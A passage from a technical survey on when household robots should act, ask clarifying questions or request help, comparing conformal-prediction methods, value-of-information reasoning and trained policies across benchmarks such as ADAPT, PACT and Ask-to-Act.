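Before a robot turns to a person, it can ask its teammates, which in practice means that all the robots choose again in a different order. One mission included taking a bottle of water to the sink. The bottle was in a closed fridge, and the first robot was torn between going to the fridge and going to the bottle. When another robot chose first, its set held only the fridge. Retrying resolved two of the five cases in which the researchers tried it. (They switched retries off for the success and help rates above.)

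A user could have answered that question but would have found it odd, because the instruction was clear about the water. Retrying avoids the question, at some risk to the statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that changing the order preserves the guarantee because the orders in the calibration cases can vary too. But the robots keep an order because it made them confident, rather than drawing one at random, so they may act on confident errors without asking.

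### Acting, asking or learning

Some doubts can't be resolved by guessing or by asking what the user meant. If the arm can't fit a block into the left-hand hole, hearing "the left one" again won't help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction to choose between carrying out an action, asking what the user meant, and asking a person to take over the controls and demonstrate.

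Their options come from the robot's own motor policy, where KnowNo's come from a language model. The policy proposes ten possible movements. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would see, simulates the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. After merging identical descriptions, the system adds "none of the above" and scores the list. The prediction set then determines the response:

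- If it contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction with the answer and scores the list again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", a person guides the arm, and the robot later trains a small corrective network on the demonstration.

Yuan and colleagues address one of KnowNo's acknowledged weaknesses by offering only outcomes that the policy seems able to produce. Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can execute whatever plan it chooses, which is why their kitchen robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks.

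They also found that the vision-language model was too confident in whatever the policy happened to propose. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A direct query tends to endorse the right-hand hole, as if left-handed people didn't exist. So the system first lists the possible intents and their probabilities, and then scores each option under each intent:

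P(option) = Σ P(option | intent) × P(intent | instruction), summed over the intents.

If the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, and no movement reaches the left-hand hole, that 10% goes to "none of the above". The probabilities over the intents are a belief in the usual sense, and calibration starts from scores that reflect the model's uncertainty much better.

The guarantee is stricter than KnowNo's as well. The set has to contain all the acceptable options, with probability at least 1 − ε, so that the robot shows the user every plausible reading and doesn't quietly settle on one. That suits "move the cup to a bin" when the user has a particular bin in mind. It suits "bring me a cola" less well, because a user who would be happy with either brand now has to choose. (Liang and colleagues also tried to calibrate for complete sets of valid options, and got sets too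 large to be useful.)

In a test on a real robot arm, the task was to place a cup in a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". With 20 ambiguous instructions, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials. Using an uncalibrated model to choose among the policy's movements raised this to 50%, adding calibration and questions raised it to 65%, and training on the human demonstrations brought it to 80%. Each 15-point gain is three trials, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

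Before the extra training, the robot took a wrong action in 2 of the 20 ambiguous trials and stopped for help in 5. Afterwards it never stopped for help, succeeded in 16 trials and took a wrong action in 4. The success rate clearly improved, but wrong actions doubled, so someone standing near the robot might not consider the change an improvement.

The system needed less physical help than two established methods of learning from human corrections. On the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. The comparison counts a spoken question as one step of intervention, which may be too few.

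### What the guarantee depends on

The most fragile assumption is that new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Homes change, and a threshold calibrated last month may no longer suit the kitchen after a new flatmate moves in or someone buys a metal bowl.

The available tests are fairly reassuring about moderate changes. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, with a target of 85%. It reached 85% with GPT-4 Turbo and 80% with GPT-3.5, a shortfall that could be chance with only 100 cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which trains a planner to produce smaller prediction sets, kept its 95% coverage on missions unlike the calibration cases and needed far less help than its baseline. Both methods held up in these tests, but the results don't establish that the guarantee still applies after such changes.

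Statisticians have partial remedies. Wang and colleagues point to robust versions of conformal prediction, which cover every source of requests within a fixed distance of the original one. Outside robotics, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This requires a good sample of new requests but not their answers, so a household robot could collect one through ordinary use. The prediction sets may grow if the requests change severely, and the paper warns that larger sets do not mean the model itself has become reliable.

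Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average across requests. If nine requests in ten are easy, a robot can meet a 90% target by getting all of those right and failing every hard one.

The guarantee also depends on the user answering correctly. If the set contains the right option in 90% of cases, the robot asks in 60%, and the user picks the wrong option one time in ten, success could fall to 84%. In longer tasks, a wrong answer also takes the robot into situations missing from the calibration sequences, which followed only correct decisions. Ren and colleagues, who assumed faithful help in all their experiments, list this as a limitation and suggest building a model of human error into the calibration.

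The error rate also treats all mistakes alike, however harmful they are. A 10% rate permits ten mistakes in a hundred requests, whether the robot puts a bowl on the wrong shelf or a metal bowl in a running microwave. An owner who lowers ε to prevent microwave accidents also gets more questions about shelves. Calibrating cooking requests separately would help, as long as someone collects enough of them and the robot can recognise one. Liang and colleagues measure unsafe actions, but their conformal threshold doesn't distinguish them from other errors, and the robot took a confident unsafe action in 1.5% of cases under their conformal version and in 1.0% under KnowNo. A more basic objection is that a robot should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption, rather than whenever it is uncertain enough.

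The guarantee accounts for unstated constraints only if the calibration labels do. If the person who labelled the cases marked "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" as correct without considering that the bowl is Anna's, the robot can meet its target while borrowing her bowl every time. The fifth option can cover "ask Anna first", but only if the language model scores it highly enough. The options describe which step to take next, so they usually won't include limits on how the robot carries it out, such as keeping the soup away from the laptop.

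## Asking only when the answer is worth its cost

Decision theory weights mistakes by their severity, whereas a target error rate treats them all alike. On this view, a robot should ask only if the answer is likely to improve the outcome by enough to outweigh the burden on the user. It need not ask about a detail that makes no difference, however unsure it is, but it may need to ask when a mistake would be disastrous, even if it is fairly sure.

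### When a question pays for itself

Suppose the plastic bowl and the metal one both hold leftovers, and the user says "empty the bowl into the bin". The robot gives a probability of 0.7 to the plastic bowl. Emptying the right bowl is worth 1, emptying the wrong one costs L, and a question costs c. If the user always answers correctly, the expected results are

acting: 0.7 − 0.3L

asking: 1 − c

so asking is better when c < 0.3(1 + L). The 1 appears in the bracket because a mistake loses the success as well as doing damage.

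If the wrong bowl holds somebody's dinner, L might be 5 and the limit on c would be 1.8. If the user had only said "bring me the bowl", L might be 0.1 and the limit 0.33. When the user is on the phone, c might be 0.5, so the robot should interrupt to ask about the leftovers but bring the plastic bowl without asking. A rule based only on confidence would treat both cases the same, because the robot's confidence is 0.7 in each.

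A question is worth asking only if its cost, c, does not exceed the value of the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of this value. It credits Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) with the expected increase in utility from learning the answer before choosing, and Howard (1967) with the most one should pay to learn it. The two measures agree here because the cost of a question is subtracted from the benefit, but they can differ for someone who is averse to risk.

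An answer has value only if it could change what the robot does. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the limit falls from 0.3(1 + L) to 0.2(1 + L). If the user is wrong three times in ten, it falls to zero. The two bowls would then be equally likely even after the user said "the metal one", so the robot would do just as well to empty the plastic one without asking.

A simpler example is a user who says "bring me a mug" when there are two identical mugs. The robot is as uncertain as it can be about which of the two the user is picturing, but either will do. Acting is worth 1 and asking is worth 1 − c, so asking is worse for any positive c. A robot that asks whenever more than one option remains would still ask.

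The calculation changes again if the user can correct a mistake afterwards. Let k be the total cost of a correction, including noticing the mistake, saying so and waiting. Acting is then worth 1 − 0.3k, so asking is better only when c < 0.3k. A question must cost less than three-tenths as much as a correction because the robot would ask every time but need correcting only three times in ten. If sending the robot back for the other bowl costs 0.2, the limit is 0.06, and a spoken question is very unlikely to cost so little.

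This assumes that the user notices the mistake. If the user notices only half the time, the limit lies midway between 0.3k and 0.3(1 + L), so with k at 0.2 and L at 5, it rises from 0.06 to 0.93. Unnoticed mistakes matter a good deal for norms, since a user who has never heard of Anna's rule won't object when the robot borrows her bowl, and Anna may not be in the room.

### Sharing a goal that only the user knows

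The robot in these examples has the same goal as the user but incomplete information about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalized this situation as what is now usually called an assistance game. Fern and colleagues had described a similar model in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDPs". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same setting and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters that the person knows and the assistant has to infer.

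In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the assistant's possible moves, so the model needs no separate rule for it. Asking is a good move when it leads to a higher shared reward than the alternatives. The person's movements and corrections, like their answers, are evidence of what they want. In principle, the reward can also cover the unstated constraints in C. For example, carrying soup over a laptop can lower the reward even if the soup arrives safely. Assistance games are therefore an attractive account of what a helpful robot should do.

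Working out the best move is difficult. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier experiments used around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, small two-dimensional grids and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings, which is closer to the variety of things people want.

Computation also limits what an assistant can learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and compares their total reward with that of the best joint strategy in hindsight. Its efficient algorithms come close to guaranteeing a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, a statement about computational complexity that most specialists think is false. This is a worst-case result, and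 ordinary kitchen tasks may be much easier, but a practical robot still has to approximate.

### Simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do the approximation with a language model. Their system, REVOIR, assumes a fixed model of how the user behaves and looks only one exchange ahead. Before each move it goes through four steps:

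1. It lists possible intents in ordinary language and gives each a weight. The language model proposes the intents and scores how well each one fits the conversation so far.
2. It estimates the value of acting. The model drafts a plan, scores the result under each intent and takes the weighted average. If the user can correct mistakes, REVOIR also simulates a correction for each intent, drafts a second attempt and subtracts the cost of the correction.
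3. It estimates the value of asking. For each of several draft questions, it simulates the answers that users with the different intents would give, updates the weights after each answer and works out how much acting would then be worth.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now, after subtracting the user's cost of reading and answering.

In symbols, for a question q and an answer a,

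V_ask = average over a of V_act(after a) − cost(q) − cost(a),

and REVOIR asks if V_ask > V_act. With the two bowls, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Each simulated user names a bowl, the robot then succeeds, and V_ask comes to 1 − c. For corrections, one version takes the chance that the user will object to be 1 minus the largest weight. That is 0.3 here, so V_act is 1 − 0.3k and REVOIR reproduces the earlier arithmetic exactly.

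The belief over intents should follow Bayes' rule, which needs the probability of the user's words under each intent. Language models can supply these probabilities, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found them too sensitive to typos and text length to rely on, so they prompt the model for a score from 0 to 10 instead. This is practical, but the resulting weights are the model's own ratings, and nobody has calibrated them as Ren and colleagues calibrated theirs.

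### Two questions about breakfast

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a household benchmark for robots that serve people with particular tastes. It has eight breakfast tasks, such as preparing an omelette, and sixteen invented users, each with a hidden list of preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The robot works in a text simulation with over 230 objects, where it can search, pour, chop, cook and ask questions.

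A language model plays the user. It has access to the persona's preferences and answers questions about them, but it won't say where the milk is, since the robot can look. It never corrects the robot unless asked. When the robot declares the task finished, a program checks the final scene against the persona's preferences. The score is the number of preferences satisfied divided by the number satisfied or violated, so a breakfast that satisfies six preferences and violates four scores 60%.

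Nguyen-Hien and colleagues changed the procedure slightly, so that REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking. The other methods could ask at any point. The results for personas that were absent from the training data and the examples were:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning prompt (ReAct) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
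| Always asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knowing the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR beat the policy that Patel and colleagues had trained for this task by 13 points and constant questioning by about 5, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained policy. For the twelve personas in each round whose preferences other methods could train on, REVOIR scored 58.8%, the trained policy 44.1% and constant questioning 52.1%. REVOIR's prompt included the true preference lists of those twelve as examples, so it already contained the correct list. The 56.0% score is therefore the better guide to how REVOIR would do with a new person.

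Asking two questions can work better than asking twenty-two, since a robot also has to use the answers it collects. Patel and colleagues found that existing language models often failed to follow preferences the user had already stated.

The ablations suggest that much of REVOIR's advantage comes from how it represents the user's preferences. Two versions compared the value of asking with the value of acting, and each asked roughly two questions. The first kept six guesses at the user's full list of preferences, while the second kept sixteen separate preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability. Without examples, the first satisfied 33.0% to 36.4% of preferences, no better than an ordinary prompt, and the second satisfied 49.2% to 51.5%.

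The comparison of values did not produce the gain by itself. A list of sixteen things people care about at breakfast is useful to a planner even if the robot asks no questions, because it leads the planner to account for drinks and side dishes. The published results don't include a run with separate preferences but no questions, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the answers.

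Each question in this test carried a penalty of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. A question was therefore worth asking if it raised expected satisfaction by 0.05 percentage points. In theory, an answer that carries no penalty can't hurt an agent that uses it properly, since the agent can still do what it would have done without it. With a penalty this small, an ideal agent would presumably keep asking while it had anything useful to learn. REVOIR stopped after two questions, about 10 points below an agent that knew the preferences. Planning mistakes may explain part of that gap, but two questions still seem too few, and REVOIR's estimate of the value of further answers was probably wrong.

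ADAPT also leaves out the severity of mistakes, which is the part of the theory that matters most for safety. Its score counts all preferences equally, so using the wrong milk is no worse than serving the coffee late. The benchmark can show whether a robot chooses useful questions, but not whether it asks more readily when a mistake would be serious.

### Corrections and longer reasoning in chat

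ADAPT has no corrections, so the only test of how REVOIR handles them is in chat. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. The agent's answer was final in one condition, while in the other a simulated user could reject it and explain what the question had meant.

With a small language model and the most generous limit on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could object, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. Under the tightest limit, letting the user object raised the total number of questions and corrections from 1.9 to 2.2. An agent that asked until its belief was concentrated enough asked more questions when the user could object, 9.9 instead of 3.9, and also received about two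 corrections.

The researchers also built a version of REVOIR that assigns value to certainty in itself. At the most generous limit and with final answers, this version asked 9.1 questions, while REVOIR asked 5.6. Its answers scored 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, and REVOIR's scored 0.553. The difference in the number of questions is much more convincing than the difference in quality. In the same condition, an ordinary agent that generated twenty responses at each turn and picked one by vote scored 0.564, but it used more than three times as much computation.

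More reasoning did not lead ordinary agents to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked very few. The quality of its answers rose only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers think the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer, without considering whether they have understood the question. A robot with a reasoning model as its planner might well do the same, but the household experiments did not vary reasoning effort.

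Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to list the actors from every version of the film instead of asking which one was meant or guessing. With some reasoning switched on, these direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise length. A robot can sometimes do the equivalent by bringing both bowls, and it should compare that option with asking. This wouldn't work if the instruction were to empty one bowl into the bin, because the robot would also throw away the contents of the wrong bowl.

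### Less doubt without a better dinner

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) also weigh questions against the disruption they cause. In their system, BALI, a robot helps a person cook, with the two taking turns. The robot infers the intended dish from the person's actions and from remarks such as "I want a quick Italian dinner." It plans a few steps ahead and prefers actions that suit the likely dishes.

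BALI asks when

H > C(t) × log n,

where H is the entropy of its belief over dishes, a standard measure of uncertainty, and n is the number of plausible dishes. The cost C(t) is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking twice in a row. Since log n is the greatest entropy that n dishes can have, the rule amounts to asking when uncertainty, as a fraction of its maximum, exceeds the current cost.

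For the bowls at 0.7 and 0.3, the fraction is 0.88. If the cost starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 over ten minutes, BALI would ask a little over two minutes after its last question. It would wait just as long if it was going to throw away the contents of the bowl as if it was going to fetch it. For the identical mugs the fraction is 1, so it would ask the pointless question even sooner. BALI estimates how much each question would reduce its uncertainty, but only to choose which one to ask. Its rule for when to ask is closer to a confidence threshold that changes over time than to a calculation of what the answer is worth.

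Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes. In one setting the robot did not know the recipes, and in another it had the full list and many examples of how to make each dish. The researchers counted unnecessary steps, all caused by the robot because the simulated cook made no mistakes.

| Setting | Questions per session | Correct guess of the dish | Unnecessary steps |
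|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes unknown, no questions | 0 | 57.5% | 4.90 |
| Recipes unknown, with questions | 1.94 | 75.2% | 4.10 |
| Recipes and methods known, no questions | 0 | 68.4% | 0.12 |
| Recipes and methods known, with questions | 1.23 | 95.0% | 0 |

When the recipes were unknown, each question saved about 0.4 of a step, so a question is worth asking if answering it is less than half as annoying as watching the robot take an unnecessary step. A larger language model reduced the number of unnecessary steps to 3.12. Most of the improvement over other methods did not come from asking questions, since methods that used only language or only actions took between 11 and 14 unnecessary steps.

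The bottom two rows are strong evidence for the decision-theoretic view. Questions raised the share of correct guesses from 68.4% to 95.0%, but the robot made few mistakes even without asking. It asked roughly ten questions for every unnecessary step it avoided. Many dishes begin the same way, so a robot can fetch the bowl and the oats without knowing whether they will become porridge or a parfait.

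There is little evidence from real kitchens. Members of the research group who had not worked on the project took part in three trials, with imitation ingredients and a stove that did not heat. In one, the robot asked "Would you use the pan or the bowl to assemble the dish?" and correctly inferred from the answer that the dish was a salad. The participant still objected when the robot later poured oil into the bowl. The robot also needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing at each step, and waiting that long for it to decide whether to interrupt may itself feel like an interruption.

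### The price hidden in a score

Counting questions and mistakes separately leaves open how many questions one mistake is worth. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, combine them into one number, which they call clarification utility:

U = Acc / (1 + AskRate).

Acc is the share of steps at which the robot gives the right help, and AskRate is the average number of questions per step. The formula is equivalent to dividing the number of correct steps by the total number of steps and questions, so each question counts as an extra step without the right help.

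This formula implicitly sets a penalty for asking a question. One more question raises U only if it adds more than U correct steps. For a robot that is right in 40 steps out of 100 and never asks, a question raises U if it has more than a 40% chance of turning a failure into a success. For a robot that is right in 80 out of 100, the chance has to be above 80%. The penalty is twice as large for the better robot, even though answering is the same trouble for the user.

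For repeated requests like the one about the bowls, acting always scores higher than asking under this formula. A robot that empties the likelier bowl scores 0.7. One that asks every time and always gets the right answer scores 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The formula doesn't include L, so the scores would be the same even if the wrong bowl held a day's worth of somebody's cooking.

He and colleagues used this measure in simulated homes, where a robot helped ten artificial people over several days, each divided into twelve hourly steps. The robot saw part of what the person was doing, remembered earlier days and could ask about the person's general intention or the specific help needed. Robots that could ask usually did better than those that had to guess, particularly when the person's activities were more varied.

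Asking more questions did not always help. A policy prompted with a few examples gave accurate help but asked the most questions, and one prompted without examples asked often for little benefit. Two trained policies were accurate with fewer questions. Another method, which reasons about its own uncertainty, had some of the highest daily utilities late in the trials, although its average accuracy was lower than the trained policies'. An owner who cared mainly about getting the right help might therefore not choose the robot with the highest utility.

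He and colleagues acknowledge that giving every question the same penalty is a simplification. It works as a rough summary when mistakes are minor and similar, as they are in these simulations. In a home where some mistakes are dangerous, reporting the number of questions alongside the harm done would be more informative.

### When the estimates are wrong

The principle is hard to fault, but the robot has to supply all the numbers. The probability of 0.7 is the most obvious weak point. Suppose an overconfident language model assigns 0.95 to the plastic bowl when users mean it only 70% of the time. With L at 1, the robot will value a question at 0.1 instead of 0.6. If the question's cost falls between those values, the robot will wrongly act without asking. A calibrated threshold ignores the stakes but corrects for this overconfidence. Ideally, a robot would use both calibrated probabilities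 and realistic costs.

Simulated users make questions look more valuable than they are likely to be in a home. In PACT, the answer replaces the robot's guess with the truth. He et al. cite evidence that their simulated people have believable daily routines, but not that they respond believably to a robot. In the ADAPT experiments, the same language model played the user and predicted the user's answers, with very similar prompts, which naturally makes those answers easier to predict than a real person's.

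Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with less helpful simulated users in the chat experiments. When the user answered one question in five with replies like "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR kept most of its advantage. This is encouraging, but a user who declines to answer is easier to deal with than one who confidently gives a wrong answer, such as "plastic" when they mean the other bowl.

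Their simulated users also complained too readily. Nine people from the university read a sample of conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases overall, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where it had rejected the answer. If real users let more mistakes pass, corrections will be rarer than the experiments suggest. This is a problem when the user hasn't noticed that something is wrong, but not when the answer was good enough.

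The scores for success come from language models too. To value a plan in ADAPT, REVOIR has the model write the plan, predict the state of the kitchen afterwards and judge which preferences that state satisfies. An error at any stage can make a useless question look valuable or a valuable one look useless. REVOIR also picks the highest-scoring of several questions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. In the chat experiments, a language model's ranking of two answers matched the human preference in 41 of the 57 cases where people had one. That is better than chance, but the system could still easily make the wrong choice when the values of asking and acting are close.

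A robot that looks only one question ahead can also miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose someone says "put the leftovers away", and the robot doesn't know which of two containers they mean or whether it goes in the fridge or the freezer. The four combinations are equally likely. Choosing the right one is worth 1, choosing a wrong one is worth −2, and leaving everything on the counter is worth 0. Learning which container is meant raises the chance of success from a quarter to a half, but acting is still worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, so the robot would do nothing. The same is true if it learns only the destination. The robot will therefore conclude that neither question is worth asking, although asking both is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking, unless it considers combining them into one question.

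The burden that questions place on the user is the least settled part of deciding when to ask. REVOIR's chat version doesn't penalize messages below a chosen number of words, so asking several short questions adds no penalty. That may suit someone typing at a desk, but not someone who has to put down a baby to answer each time. Researchers have to measure how much interruptions burden people, but a user can at least tell the robot to ask more or less often.

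Users will find it much harder to put a number on how bad a rare disaster would be. If a mistake would do 1,000 times as much harm as the task does good, a robot that is 99.9% sure it is right should still ask, even if the inconvenience of the question cancels out the task's whole benefit. If the mistake would do only 100 times as much harm, asking is worthwhile only when the inconvenience is at most a tenth of that benefit. Very few people could say which figure is right for a kitchen fire, yet the robot's behaviour depends on it.

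A robot can also overlook a potential harm entirely. REVOIR simulates answers only from the intents on its list. The prompt for the breakfast tasks suggests ingredients, cooking methods, dietary restrictions and ways of serving, but not who owns the dishes. If no intent on the list includes "ask Anna before using her bowl", no simulated answer will mention it, and the robot will assign no value to asking who owns the bowl.

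## Training robots to ask

Designers can add a rule to a finished planner that tells it when to ask, based on a confidence threshold or an estimate of how useful an answer would be. The alternative is to train a single policy that can move, look or ask at every step, and let it learn from experience which to do.

The case for this is that the choices depend on one another. If someone calls "bring me the bowl" from another room, a robot that has found one bowl can't tell whether the request is ambiguous until it has looked for others. What it should ask depends on what it finds, since "the plastic one?" helps only if the bowls differ in material. The answer then affects where the robot should look next.

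The value of a question also depends on what the robot can do with the answer. *CLEAT* (2026), a training method for interactive agents in general, measures this value by comparing two continuations of the agent's current policy from the same point, one with the question and one without. Suppose a robot takes the plastic bowl by default and is right 70% of the time. Early in training it ignores the user's reply, so asking gains nothing. Once it follows the reply 95% of the time, the same question raises its success rate by 25 percentage points. A rule for when to ask that was tuned before training would therefore be wrong afterward.

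In practice, training does not always give better results. On the breakfast tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' value calculation outscored a policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for those tasks.

### Blocks and boiled potatoes

Early work treated the decision to ask as a prediction problem. For *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (2023), Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected building instructions in a Minecraft-like world as part of the IGLU project. One crowd worker built something for a minute and described it. Another tried to follow the description, or marked it as unclear and wrote a question. Workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. Most of their questions were about the colour, number or position of the blocks, or about which existing blocks to change.

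A language model that saw only the instruction predicted these judgements with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) Adding a written description of the blocks already in place raised the score to 0.76. This gain is small given that ambiguity depends on the scene. The reason may be that the instruction alone often makes it obvious that a colour or number is missing.

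In a separate task, models chose what to ask by ranking questions that people had written. The best model scored 0.596 on a measure that gives 1 when the right question is ranked first and 0.5 when it is ranked second. Neither test shows whether an answer would have led to a better building. A later release, *IDAT* (2024), has about 9,000 instructions and a platform where people can evaluate agents directly. The agents' scores were still low.

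*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) moved the problem to simulated household tasks such as boiling a potato. At each step, the robot predicts its next action and the object involved. If the predictions are too uncertain, it drafts several question-and-answer pairs, picks one that suits the situation, and "asks" the question if the answer reduces its uncertainty.

The robot therefore has the answer before it decides to ask. Some answers come from templates filled in with facts from the simulator, and others from the robot's own prediction of what it should do next, so no user is involved. The decision to ask is also less learned than the paper suggests, because it depends on a threshold the researchers chose using validation data.

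Asking raised the share of completed tasks from 15.1% to 15.8% in familiar rooms and from 4.9% to 5.7% in new ones. In familiar rooms, the share of task conditions met rose more, from 15.7% to 19.2%. In a version limited to template questions, the robot asked about 44 questions per task, already more than most people would tolerate. Asking at every third step gave better results but took 102 questions.

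### Finding the right cup

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that chooses between moving and asking. In their simulated task, Ask-to-Act, a robot gets an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups, only one of which the user wants. The robot sees only what is in front of its camera, so it must find the cups before it can work out how they differ.

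At each step, the policy either picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up an object, or writes a question. The simulator carries out the skills reliably, so the experiment tests the policy's decisions rather than its dexterity. The robot may ask whether the user wants a particular object, or whether the object is a particular size or on a particular piece of furniture. The user answers yes or no.

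The policy is a small language model that also accepts images. Ramrakhya and colleagues compress each image from 729 units of input to 4, which leaves room for a long history of what the robot has seen, done and heard. They train the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, for 50 million steps in 63 simulated scenes.

Another language model, Llama 3, helps to produce the reward. It receives a text description of the whole scene and the instruction, along with details of the object that the user wants. It lists the subgoals and the question sequences that would identify the object efficiently. The reward at each step is then

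r = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

Each of the first four terms applies only at steps where its event occurs. The useful questions in a task are worth 1 point in total, so each earns a third of a point if the task needs three. By default, the question budget is the smallest number of questions that can resolve the ambiguity. The final 0.01 is a penalty for each additional step.

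The tests used 20 scenes that were absent from training. In the "new tasks" condition the ambiguity was also harder, for example with three or four candidate objects where training had only two. The question columns show how many questions each method asked for every one that was necessary:

| Method | Success, new scenes | Questions | Success, new tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole scene given as text | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
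| GPT-4o, text, has to explore | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Policy trained on demonstrations | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| The same, unable to ask | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% | 0 |

The top two rows, both for GPT-4o with worked examples in the prompt, are the best evidence that looking and asking are hard to separate. GPT-4o did the task almost perfectly without training when it knew where everything was, but its score fell by 34 points in new scenes and 46 on new tasks when it had to explore. The policy trained with reinforcement learning did better than the exploring GPT-4o, even though the policy had to work from images.

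It also beat a policy that imitated about 40,000 successful demonstrations, by 42 points in new scenes and 31 on new tasks. A scripted expert produced those demonstrations by exploring the whole scene and then asking questions written by a language model. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of trial and error, since 40,000 demonstrations provide much less experience than 50 million steps.

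The imitating policy asked more economically. Ramrakhya and colleagues score economy with

score = success / (1 + |relevant questions − minimum| + irrelevant questions),

so a robot that fetches the right cup after one question too many earns 0.5, as does one that guesses correctly when it should have asked once. In new scenes the imitating policy averaged 46.9%, barely below its success rate, which means that it asked almost exactly the right number of questions whenever it succeeded. The policy trained by reinforcement averaged 63.2%, well below its success rate of 89.8%. On new tasks it averaged 32.4%, about the same as the exploring GPT-4o at 32.2%, because its extra questions cancelled out its extra successes.

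### How much comes from experience

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained policies on simpler rewards. A policy rewarded only for success, with a small penalty for each step, never succeeded and never asked a question. Adding a reward for subgoals, such as picking up the right cup, raised the success rate in new scenes to 34.9%, below the 37.3% that a robot would reach by picking a candidate at random and moving it perfectly. This second policy asked almost four times as many questions as it needed, but the answers evidently helped it little.

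The full reward worked because it included a signal for which questions were useful. This weakens the claim that a robot can learn to ask from experience. The robot learned when to explore and how to combine questions with movement, but its standard for a good question came from a language model with access to the whole scene and the answer. The results might be much worse if that model were less reliable or had to judge open-ended questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how accurate the rewards have to be.

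The policy may also have learned a strategy that a designer could have programmed directly. In one successful example, it explores until it has found all four cups, then asks a series of questions and fetches the right one. *ProCompNav* (2026) builds this order into a robot that has to find a particular object. The robot first collects the candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions chosen to tell them apart. The paper reports a higher success rate and shorter user responses on a benchmark for this kind of search, and argues that asking the questions together interrupts the user less. The fixed order wastes effort when an early answer such as "it's in the kitchen" would have made most of the search unnecessary. A learned policy could ask earlier in such cases, but the results for Ask-to-Act don't show how often it does.

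### One model to talk and another to move

Ask-to-Act leaves out the physical difficulty of picking things up. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a system that asks questions and then controls a real robot arm directly. Its two main parts are a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, which handles the dialogue, and a diffusion model, which refines random numbers into a short sequence of movements.

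The module connecting the dialogue model to the action model turned out to be important. This small module uses the dialogue model's representation of the instruction to adjust its representation of the camera image, so the action model receives different signals for "put the apple on the plate" and "put the peach on the plate", even if the table looks the same. Lin and colleagues found that in OpenVLA-OFT, an existing VLA that failed all their tasks, the corresponding signals for different fruits were over 98% similar.

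They trained the system in two stages:

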